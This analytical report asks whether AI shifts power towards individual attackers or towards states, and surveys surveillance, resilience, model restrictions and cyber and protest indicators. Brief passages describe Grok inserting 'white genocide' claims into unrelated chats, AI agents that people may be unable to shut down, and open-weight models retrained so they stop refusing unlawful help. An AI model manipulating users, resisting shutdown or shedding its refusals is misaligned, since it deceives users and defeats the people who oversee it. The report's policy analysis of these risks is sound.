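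The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Its operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. AI made the articles and comments easier to write, but the articles could reach far more people because established outlets published them.

OpenAI said the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". OpenAI can't see campaigns that use open-weight models, and those could look different. Still, these two cases fit the experiments, since both groups had easy access to good writing and spent much of their effort finding a credible way to reach an audience.

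Companies that run social networks and popular chatbots have much of that access, as do broadcasters and governments that control their own media. Using it crudely can backfire. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed. Velez and colleagues think outside auditors could catch subtler attempts by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

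Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Groups that already have members or supporters to contact should gain more than someone acting alone. Suppliers of closed models would keep some influence over these campaigns, because they can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

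## What each outcome would mean for governing

AI's effect on the capability gap matters to most people because it bears on whether the government can enforce its rules and whether society can constrain the government. Either can be true without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| Condition | Taxation | Policing | Elections | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accountable state:** enforces its rules, and society constrains it | Most people pay, and voters influence the rates | Police solve crimes and answer to courts | Losers leave office | Critics organise openly |
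| **Despotic state:** enforces its rules without constraint | The ruler takes what the ruler wants | Police can reach almost anyone, including peaceful opponents | The ruler can't lose | Critics hide, leave or go to prison |
| **Weak state:** can't enforce its rules, but society constrains it | Many people avoid paying | People rely on neighbours or private guards | Votes count, but winners can't carry out their promises | Critics have little to fear from officials but may face private violence |
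| **Predatory state:** can't enforce its rules and faces no constraint | Officials and gangs extort whoever is within reach | Police protect whoever pays them | Armed groups or corrupt officials decide the result | Critics are in danger from officials and gangs |

Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor corresponds to the first row. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI to score how powerful state and society have been in different countries over time. The UK and the US end up strong on both, while the state dominates in China after 1949 and Iran after 1979. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ends at about 3.2 on both scores, while Colombia ends at 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society. These results mostly match Acemoglu and Robinson's own classification, but the AI models may have learned that classification from their book.

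AI could push an accountable state towards either weakness or despotism, and elections could continue on schedule in both cases.

### When attacks and surveillance both increase

A government can become much better at stopping attacks while its people become less safe. Suppose people plan 10 serious attacks a year and the police stop half of them, so 5 succeed. AI then makes such attacks much easier, and people plan 1,000. Even if better surveillance lets the police stop 99% of them, 10 succeed.

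A country like this doesn't fit neatly in any one row of the table. The government could enforce tax and traffic laws almost perfectly, and the few cases it missed would do little harm. But mass murders would still happen often enough to frighten people, and each one would give officials a reason to ask for more surveillance. Elections might still take place, but opposition parties would have to organise under a system built to catch terrorists.

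The danger from individuals is still mostly a forecast. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as credible. Their judgment doesn't establish how likely such an attack is, and laboratory trials so far haven't shown that AI lets beginners make a biological weapon.

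### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s how to make one from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Governments could ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass, but someone would leak or rediscover the secret, and pieces of glass would remain everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and governments rely on informants, police raids and summary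 executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

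- States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

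Some partial remedies would reduce the risk surprisingly little. Suppose devastation requires somewhere between one and a million successful attackers, and the threshold is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. If 1,000 people are willing to attack and all succeed, the chance of devastation is 50%. Halving their number lowers the chance only to 45%. If the police stopped 99% of them, 10 would remain and the chance would still be 17%.

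Bostrom therefore argues that a general solution needs extremely reliable preventive policing, which stops people before they act. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. If this cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world economic output.

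He also argues for stronger global governance, because a dangerous group could operate from any country that refused to monitor its people. A global institution could also stop states from using a black-ball weapon on each other, which domestic policing can't do.

### Could the remedy create a tyranny?

Bostrom accepts that a system able to stop any terrorist can also stop any dissident. He writes that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, people might never get to try anything else. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

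Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears to build the system, because building it would take years and the warning could come only hours or days before an attack. Governments could build it early and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

To reduce that risk, he suggests "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to approve the system's operation, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis.

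These safeguards would work better against a corrupt official than against a leader who can choose everyone whose approval the system requires. Bostrom's human officers could refuse to pursue peaceful critics, but such a leader could replace many of them with AI.

The choice also depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the system would cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 1% but raise the chance of lasting despotism from 5% to 20%. Building it would make sense only if devastation were more than about 1.7 times as bad as the despotism. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that such estimates are mostly guesses, because there are no similar past events to learn from. They recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own main assumptions turned out to be wrong.

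### Building defences that don't rely on surveillance

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes in *d/acc* (2025) speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. Bostrom had already proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. Buterin adds that the protection shouldn't give more power to a central authority. He rejects Bostrom's surveillance tag because governments and armies are often dangerous themselves.

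Buterin imagines a 2042 pandemic that clean indoor air and pocket virus testers help stop, even though only 60% of people follow the advice. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of infected people stay home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak shrinks. The authorities don't need to identify the attacker or track anyone's movements.

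Besides air filters, which can't protect people from a secret police force, Buterin supports cryptographic tools that let people share data or prove something about themselves without giving up their privacy. He is also concerned about companies. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* covers his December 2025 essay on preventing concentrated power, in which he proposes making products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission.

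The objection Buterin took most seriously is that powerful AI might arrive before the defences do. One of his answers is legal liability. Users would pay for the damage they caused with AI, and so might the AI's developers and the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacked to cause a catastrophe. Owners such as power companies would then have a stronger reason to secure their networks. Liability wouldn't deter someone willing to die, and Buterin admits that it is only a stopgap. Bostrom warns that for some weapons, attackers might keep the advantage however far technology advances.

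### Making society more resilient

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They conclude that preventing dangerous uses can't be enough, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. A resilient society can take a shock and keep working. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for helping society adapt.

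Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute divides resilience measures into four groups. Three should help whatever happens with AI:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building expertise in government and funding research on risks
- creating specific defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers

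The remaining group of measures includes promoting competition and releasing open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think these will help if AI spreads gradually, as earlier technologies did, but admit that the same measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Resilience can protect people from both individuals and the state. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is harder to extort, and a free press can expose officials who misuse their power. But resilience requires thousands of organisations to change, and Kapoor and colleagues also argue that organisations change slowly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

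Resilience is also less useful against a disaster from which society can't recover, though it can still make one less likely. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks, identifying attackers, and recovering afterwards. Someone who wants to destroy civilisation may not care about being identified, but early detection could stop an outbreak from becoming a pandemic.

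### Restricting models and chips

Another approach is to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five ways developers already try to do this. They remove dangerous material from training data, train models to behave safely, monitor what users do, limit who gets access, and test models before release.

These methods work best on closed models, but *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that thieves could take even those if companies protect the weights poorly. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility. Better security would make theft harder but could also tie the companies more closely to the government. Open-weight models are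 about six months behind closed ones, so restrictions that cover only closed models would delay a determined attacker by roughly that long.

Restricting open-weight models too would give governments more time. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that as training gets cheaper, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the rules. With fewer suppliers, more services would also rely on the same model, so a single flaw could expose all of them.

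Governments may find chips easier to control than AI models. Export controls have historically worked much less well on software and data than on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*.

Buterin suggests an emergency "soft pause" to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, but he would use it only if liability weren't enough. Chips in large data centres would stop working unless they received three digital signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them not linked to any military. The signatures would work for every device or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

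Unlike export controls, a soft pause would restrain powerful states as well as their rivals. But it wouldn't affect ordinary computers, so it couldn't stop someone from misusing a model they had already downloaded. It would also shut down defensive and medical systems that relied on the same data centres. Buterin expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years, so he treats the pause as a way to gain time to develop better defences.

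### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, it could also take over their duty to refuse unlawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that advanced AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. The proposal builds on the law for human agents, who must still obey the law when they act for someone else.

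Punishment might not work on AI agents the way it works on people. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that their motives may be very different from ours, and that people may be unable to shut down the most capable ones. It therefore discusses designing AI agents to treat the law as binding even when nobody can punish them.

An AI system like this could refuse to help a thief break into a bank or a president cancel an election. But a thief can train an open-weight model not to refuse. A president could have engineers do the same, unless other people could detect the change and stop it.

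The law is also a poor safeguard when the ruler writes it. An AI system that followed Iranian law would help the police find women who weren't covering their hair. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people disagree about when a subordinate should refuse an order, and even courts can disagree about the law. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders the arrest of election officials. One court blocks the order and another allows it. If the AI system obeys until the courts agree, the president may already have won. If it refuses, it may block a lawful response to a real emergency.

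### Limiting what officials can do with data

Rules on official data can make it harder for a government to track its opponents, whichever company supplies its equipment. Some American cities, including Denver, are dropping licence-plate cameras made by Flock. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) doubts that switching to a rival such as Axon will make a difference, and quotes an article saying that Axon's cameras can also collect far more than plate numbers.

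Suppose a city's cameras record a million cars a day. If the police keep the records for a year, they have 365 million sightings and can reconstruct where a journalist drove last spring. If they must delete the records after a week unless a judge approves an exception, they have about 7 million sightings and can still look for a car stolen yesterday.

Bullock and colleagues recommend combining limits on official data with privacy technology and human oversight. Under these limits, investigators may sometimes lose a record they later need. The limits also do little to stop criminals, and they fail if the government can ignore the courts.

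### Comparing the remedies

The case for each remedy depends on a forecast. For example, preventive policing makes sense if individuals will soon be able to cause mass destruction, while data limits matter most if the state is becoming too powerful.

| Remedy | Whom it strengthens | Cost if the forecast is wrong | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive policing | The state | People lose their privacy for little extra safety | With difficulty, since a ruler could use it to stop opponents |
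| Defensive technology | Individuals, communities and small organisations | Money spent on protection that nobody needed, or that came too late | Usually |
| Societal resilience | Public institutions, the press and local services | Unused backups, or a disaster too large for recovery | Usually, but nobody can recall released weights |
| Limits on models | Large developers and governments that work with them | Researchers and defenders lose useful tools | Yes, though lost competition may not return |
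| Emergency limits on chips | The bodies that control the signatures | Lost research and interrupted services | Yes, if those bodies agree to resume |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Courts, legislatures and whoever trains the models | AI may refuse to help in a lawful emergency | Yes, by retraining, but an abusive leader could do this too |
| Limits on official data | Citizens and courts | The police may miss a plot | A legislature can relax the rules quickly |

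Two of the hardest steps to undo would help opposite sides. Building a mass surveillance system could leave citizens unable to remove an abusive government, while releasing the weights of a dangerous model could permanently help attackers. A government that doesn't know which danger is greater has good reason to delay both steps.

### Measures that help in either case

The safest investments reduce the damage an individual can do without giving officials new power over everyone else:

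- **Secure software and clean air:** Installing software fixes quickly and improving ventilation protect people whoever the attacker is. Monitoring sewage for viruses can reveal an outbreak without recording where each person goes.
- **DNA screening:** Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. This involves some surveillance, but only of people who order DNA.
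- **Whistleblower protection:** An employee who can safely report a problem might expose a company that is hiding a dangerous model or a minister who is misusing police data.
- **Trained people:** Staff who can run a power grid or benefits office without AI can keep it working when the AI fails. They can also refuse an unlawful order, which makes them useful against both attackers and would-be despots.

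These measures cost money. A benefits office that keeps experienced staff saves less from automation, and a small hospital may need public money to secure its computers.

Some of these measures could also strengthen an existing dictatorship. Secure government computers would keep out criminals, but they would make it harder for journalists and dissidents to learn what the police were doing.

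## Early signs that would tell the outcomes apart

A government that delays building a mass surveillance system, or a developer that delays releasing a dangerous model, gains time to find out which danger is growing. That time helps only if somebody is tracking figures that can distinguish the outcomes. Many of the figures reported in the news could rise whether AI was narrowing the capability gap, widening it or strengthening both sides.

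### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator takes different values under different outcomes and changes early enough for people to act on it. Someone also has to measure it regularly and consistently, and the people it describes shouldn't be able to fake it easily. Few indicators meet all four conditions. A lone attacker releasing an engineered virus would be strong evidence of a narrowing gap, but it would come too late. Surveillance budgets change early, but governments can hide them.

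The likelihood ratio measures how far a sign should change someone's mind. It is the probability of seeing the sign under one outcome divided by the probability of seeing it under another. Suppose a reader thinks a narrowing gap and a widening gap are equally likely, odds of 1 to 1. The reader then sees a sign that had a 60% chance of appearing if the gap was narrowing and a 30% chance if it was widening. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of narrowing should become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. An equally strong sign in the other direction should bring the probability back to 50%. A sign with a 90% chance of appearing either way should change nothing, even if it is alarming.

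Starting from even odds, two independent signs that each double the odds would raise them to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if one event caused both signs, the second adds little or nothing, and the probability stays near 67%. For instance, a strong new open-weight model could both shorten the open-weight lag and help attackers exploit flaws sooner, so the two signs shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.

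These ratios are guesses, because nobody has enough past cases to calculate them for AI. Writing them down before seeing the data still makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

### Who carries out cyberattacks

The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, covers 3,416 politically relevant cyber operations that began between 2000 and 2024. It lists states and their affiliates separately from non-state groups and individual hackers, so the data could in principle show individuals catching up with states.

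The total number of cyber operations is a poor guide, because it fell while AI models became much better at hacking. EuRepoC recorded 224 operations in the third quarter of 2025 (Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath, 2025, *Cyber Conflict Briefing*) and 162 in the second quarter of 2026, 9% below the long-term average (Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Conflict Briefing*).

The share of operations by type of attacker is more useful, but investigators had attributed only about 56% of the 162 operations, or roughly 91. If they had traced nine of those to individuals, individuals would account for 10% of the attributed operations. Individuals' share of all 162 could be anywhere from 6% to 49%, depending on who was behind the other 71.

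Some attributions also turn out to be wrong. Analysts first described NoName057(16), the most active group attacking European targets in 2025, as volunteers who supported Russia. According to *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026), the United States and its partners concluded in December 2025 that an organisation set up on behalf of the Kremlin had created the group, paid for some of its infrastructure and helped choose its targets. Anyone who had counted the group's attacks as a gain for individuals would have had to count them as a state's instead. States also pose as criminals. In the second quarter of 2026, researchers linked an apparently criminal ransomware operation to an Iranian state group.

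Counting methods also make the trends harder to interpret. EuRepoC widened its criteria in March 2023, which explains part of the later rise. In the European Union, recorded operations fell from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, while targets rose from 357 to 388. One campaign against many organisations can count as a single operation, so a state's share of operations may be much smaller than its share of victims.

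### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

Several organisations measure how soon attackers exploit a software flaw, but they use different start and end points. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a catalogue of exploited flaws kept by the security firm VulnCheck. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated. Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, measures the time until the US agency CISA lists a flaw as exploited. The website Zero Day Clock tracks the first working exploit, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack.

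| Source | What it measures | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Share exploited by the day of publication | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |
| Garrity | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Kutscher | Mean time to exploitation, counted from the fix | 63 days in 2018 | −7 days in 2025 |
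| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Zero Day Clock | Time from publication to a working exploit | About a year in 2021 | About a day in 2026 |

The 2018 figure comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and the readings in the last row come from Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*.

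The mean can be negative even when attackers usually strike after a fix exists. If they exploited nine flaws 10 days after the fix and one flaw 200 days before it, the mean would be −11 days. Zero Day Clock avoids this by using a median and setting negative values to zero, so the two series aren't comparable.

Recent figures also tend to look too short. StackHawk (2026), a security company, points out that a flaw published in spring 2026 and first exploited in 2029 can't appear in the data yet. VulnCheck's median could also fall without attackers working any faster, simply because they have more new flaws to choose from. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number of exploited ones grew by 10%.

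The catalogues differ widely. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws, compared with 239 in Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* and 82 on CISA's list. It therefore makes sense to follow one catalogue over time. The steadiest measure may be the number of flaws that attackers exploit within 31 days of publication. Garrity counted about 200 for the first half of 2026 and gives comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

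We can't tell from these speeds whether the attacker was a government or an individual. An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 is more informative about individuals. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. An individual could afford that, and even a user who installed every update on the day it arrived would have been exposed.

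Attackers had not made much use of AI-discovered flaws by mid-2026. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could link to AI-assisted discovery, they had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which was close to the rate for all flaws. GLM-5.3 came out after then, so the figure for the second half of the year will be a better test.

### Internet freedom and democracy scores

Freedom House, an American non-profit, has found that internet freedom has fallen worldwide for 16 years in a row. In the year to May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries it assessed and improved in 8 (Vesteinsson, 2026, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*). The previous edition covered 72 countries, and conditions worsened in 27 and improved in 17 (Freedom House, 2025).

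The share of countries in decline rose from 38% to 42%, but Freedom House had paused coverage of 34 countries, so the change may only reflect which ones it still covered. A government can weaken an indicator like this by ending its funding. The project had already lost its US government funding and had to end long-standing contracts with researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*.

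Broader indices show a similar pattern. Political rights and civil liberties deteriorated in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35, according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and finds that the level of democracy for the average person in the world is back to its 1978 level. That average depends heavily on a few very populous countries.

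These declines began long before ChatGPT, so another bad year is weak evidence about AI's effects. And the scores measure how rulers treat people rather than how capable the state is.

A government's actions during a crackdown reveal more than its annual score. Iran imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days during the protests of January 2026. After American and Israeli strikes began in February, it cut most people off again for about 88 days. A government that could reliably identify the organisers would have less need to disconnect everyone else. By May, Iranian providers were selling access to the global internet at five times the normal price to customers who accepted surveillance. This suggests a move towards more selective control, although the war makes it hard to generalise from Iran.

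### Whether protests succeed

*Corruption, Overreach, and Hardship* (Lee and Carothers, 2025) reports that new large anti-government protests began in more than 70 countries in 2025, and that protesters forced out the prime ministers of Nepal and Mongolia. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, listed over 113 significant protests in its *Global Protest Tracker* for the twelve months to February 2026. More than 15 were in countries that Freedom House rates "not free".

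Protest counts are hard to interpret because trackers can't include marches that the police prevented. Results are also slow to become clear. Bulgaria's government fell after three weeks of protest, while demonstrations in Georgia had lasted 500 days by Easter 2026 with little success at home (Mantoiu, 2026, *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026*).

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful over the longer term. Nonviolence International's *From Social Media to the Frontline* summarises research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that over 40% of nonviolent revolutionary campaigns succeeded from the 1960s until about 2010, but under 34% have since. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab puts the failure rate of mass movements demanding democracy at about 90% since 2010, though that figure probably covers a different set of movements. *The Future of Nonviolent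 Resistance*, written during the pandemic, already described protest as becoming less effective, so today's AI can't have started the decline.

### Whether governments can enforce their rules

Australia is running a large but imperfect test of enforcement. Since December 2025 it has required major social media platforms to keep out children under 16, many of whom want to stay. The platforms had removed about 5 million accounts by March 2026, but in one early survey 85% of under-16s still used social media. In another study, more than 60% of 14- and 15-year-olds still used it, and 57% of those users said they had manipulated the age checks, which would be about a third of the whole age group.

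The surveys are a better measure of what the government achieved than the number of deleted accounts, which reflects its effort. Neither isolates the effect of AI, since children can also get past the checks by lying about their birthday or using a parent's face. Researchers could measure that effect better by trying to pass the same age checks every year with the best open-weight AI tools.

The apparent effect of enforcement against hackers can depend on when it is measured. In July 2025, police in eleven European countries and the United States acted against the hacker group NoName057(16), damaging its infrastructure and arresting two people. The group was active again within about a week. But after further police action, EuRepoC recorded no attacks by the group in the second quarter of 2026. It may have stopped, or its members may be working under another name.

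### Nine indicators and their likely readings

The first table shows what each indicator should look like under each outcome. "Both gain" means individuals get better at causing harm while states get better at monitoring and policing.

| Indicator | Gap narrows | Gap widens | Both gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | Shrinks to weeks | Grows beyond a year | Stays at several months |
| Who carries out major cyberattacks | Individuals' share rises | States' share rises | Individuals disrupt more, and states spy more |
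| Time from fix to attack | Lone attackers beat most organisations | Most organisations install fixes first | Large organisations keep up, and small ones don't |
| Public and government compute | Anyone can rent or own enough | Governments reserve a growing share | Both grow |
| Government-only access to models | Days or none | A year or more | Months, for a few dangerous abilities |
| Surveillance spending per person | Rises, but police find no more offenders | Rises, and few people escape | Rises, and skilled people still escape |
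| Style of crackdown | Shutdowns and mass force | Early arrests of organisers | Early arrests, but force against large crowds |
| Protest outcomes | More governments give way | Fewer protests start or succeed | Protests form faster, but police stop more of them |
| Rule enforcement | Evasion rises despite more effort | Evasion falls with fewer officers | Most people comply, and skilled people evade |

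The lead times in the second table are rough judgements of how much earlier each indicator would move than the capability gap as a whole.

| Indicator | Where to look | Lead time | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | AISI and Epoch AI | 3–12 months | A few developers' release dates |
| Who carries out major cyberattacks | EuRepoC | None, and data arrive a year late | Missing or false attributions |
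| Time from fix to attack | Garrity and Kutscher | 3–6 months | Incomplete recent data |
| Public and government compute | Chip ownership estimates and public contracts | 1–3 years | Governments can rent or seize compute |
| Government-only access to models | Developers' announcements and court records | 6–18 months | Safety testing can look like exclusive use |
| Surveillance spending per person | Procurement notices and budgets | 1–2 years | Falling prices and secret budgets |
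| Style of crackdown | Vesteinsson and local court records | Months | War |
| Protest outcomes | Carnegie Endowment | None | Economic crises and divided elites |
| Rule enforcement | Repeated surveys and test evasions | 6–12 months | Changes in penalties and effort |

Protest outcomes belong in the table because they show how well organised society, rather than a lone individual, can hold a government to account.

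### Signs that fit every outcome

A rise in total cyberattacks would help tell the outcomes apart only if investigators could establish who was behind the additional attacks and how much harm they did. The total could rise because more individuals were able to attack, which would fit a narrowing gap, or because state hackers had automated their work, which would fit a widening one. It could also rise because both had gained, or because detection had improved.

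Surveillance on its own is just as ambiguous, because a government might buy cameras when it is gaining control or when it is afraid of losing it. Spending figures also need to be adjusted for price. If AI cuts the cost of analysing an hour of footage to a tenth, a police force that halves its budget can still analyse five times as much. It is more useful to track whether the police then catch more of the people they are looking for, and whether those people are criminals or critics of the government.

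The number of flaws that AI discovers is misleading too, because it matters much less than whether attackers or defenders act on them first.

### Thresholds that should change a reader's mind

The thresholds below are this report's own estimates and don't come from any source. Each marks the point where we judge a reading to be roughly twice as likely under one outcome as under the other. People with better data should revise them.

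| Indicator | Evidence for a narrowing gap | Evidence for a widening gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag in hacking | Averages under 2 months for a year | Averages over 12 months for a year |
| Who carries out major cyberattacks | Individuals' share of attributed attacks doubles in two years | Individuals' share halves in two years |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days | Over 400 in each of two half-years, with lone attackers behind many of them | Under 100 in each of two half-years |
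| Government-only access to models | No government gets a major new ability over a month early for two years | Governments keep a major new ability to themselves for a year |
| Compute reserved for governments | Stays under 1% of the world total while personal computers run models under 3 months behind the best | Passes 10% of the world total |
| Australia's social media ban | Over 60% of under-16s still use the platforms in December 2027, despite stricter checks | Under 20% still do |
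| Mass pro-democracy movements in countries with advanced AI surveillance | At least 3 of the next 10 succeed | None of the next 30 succeeds |

The lag has recently been about six months, so reaching either threshold would be a clear change. The count of exploited flaws has barely changed since 2024, and its thresholds are set at double and half that count. The figures on attackers are best used after a year, because many attributions come late.

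The protest thresholds are uneven because failure is already normal. If each movement has a 10% chance of success, there is about a 35% chance of ten failures in a row, so such a run would be weak evidence of change. The chance of thirty in a row is only about 4%. The chance of three or more successes in ten attempts is about 7%, so even a few successes would be surprising.

Readings that cross thresholds on both sides may not cancel out. Suppose a reader gives each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance. Individuals' share of major cyberattacks then doubles, which the reader had thought 60% likely if the gap was narrowing or if both sides were gaining, but 20% likely if it was widening. Police in several countries also begin arresting organisers before protests start, which the reader had thought 60% likely if the gap was widening or if both sides were gaining, but 20% likely if it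 was narrowing. If the two signs are independent under each outcome, the chance that both sides are gaining rises to 60%, and the other two outcomes fall to 20% each. A reader who had considered only narrowing and widening, and started with even odds, would still have even odds.
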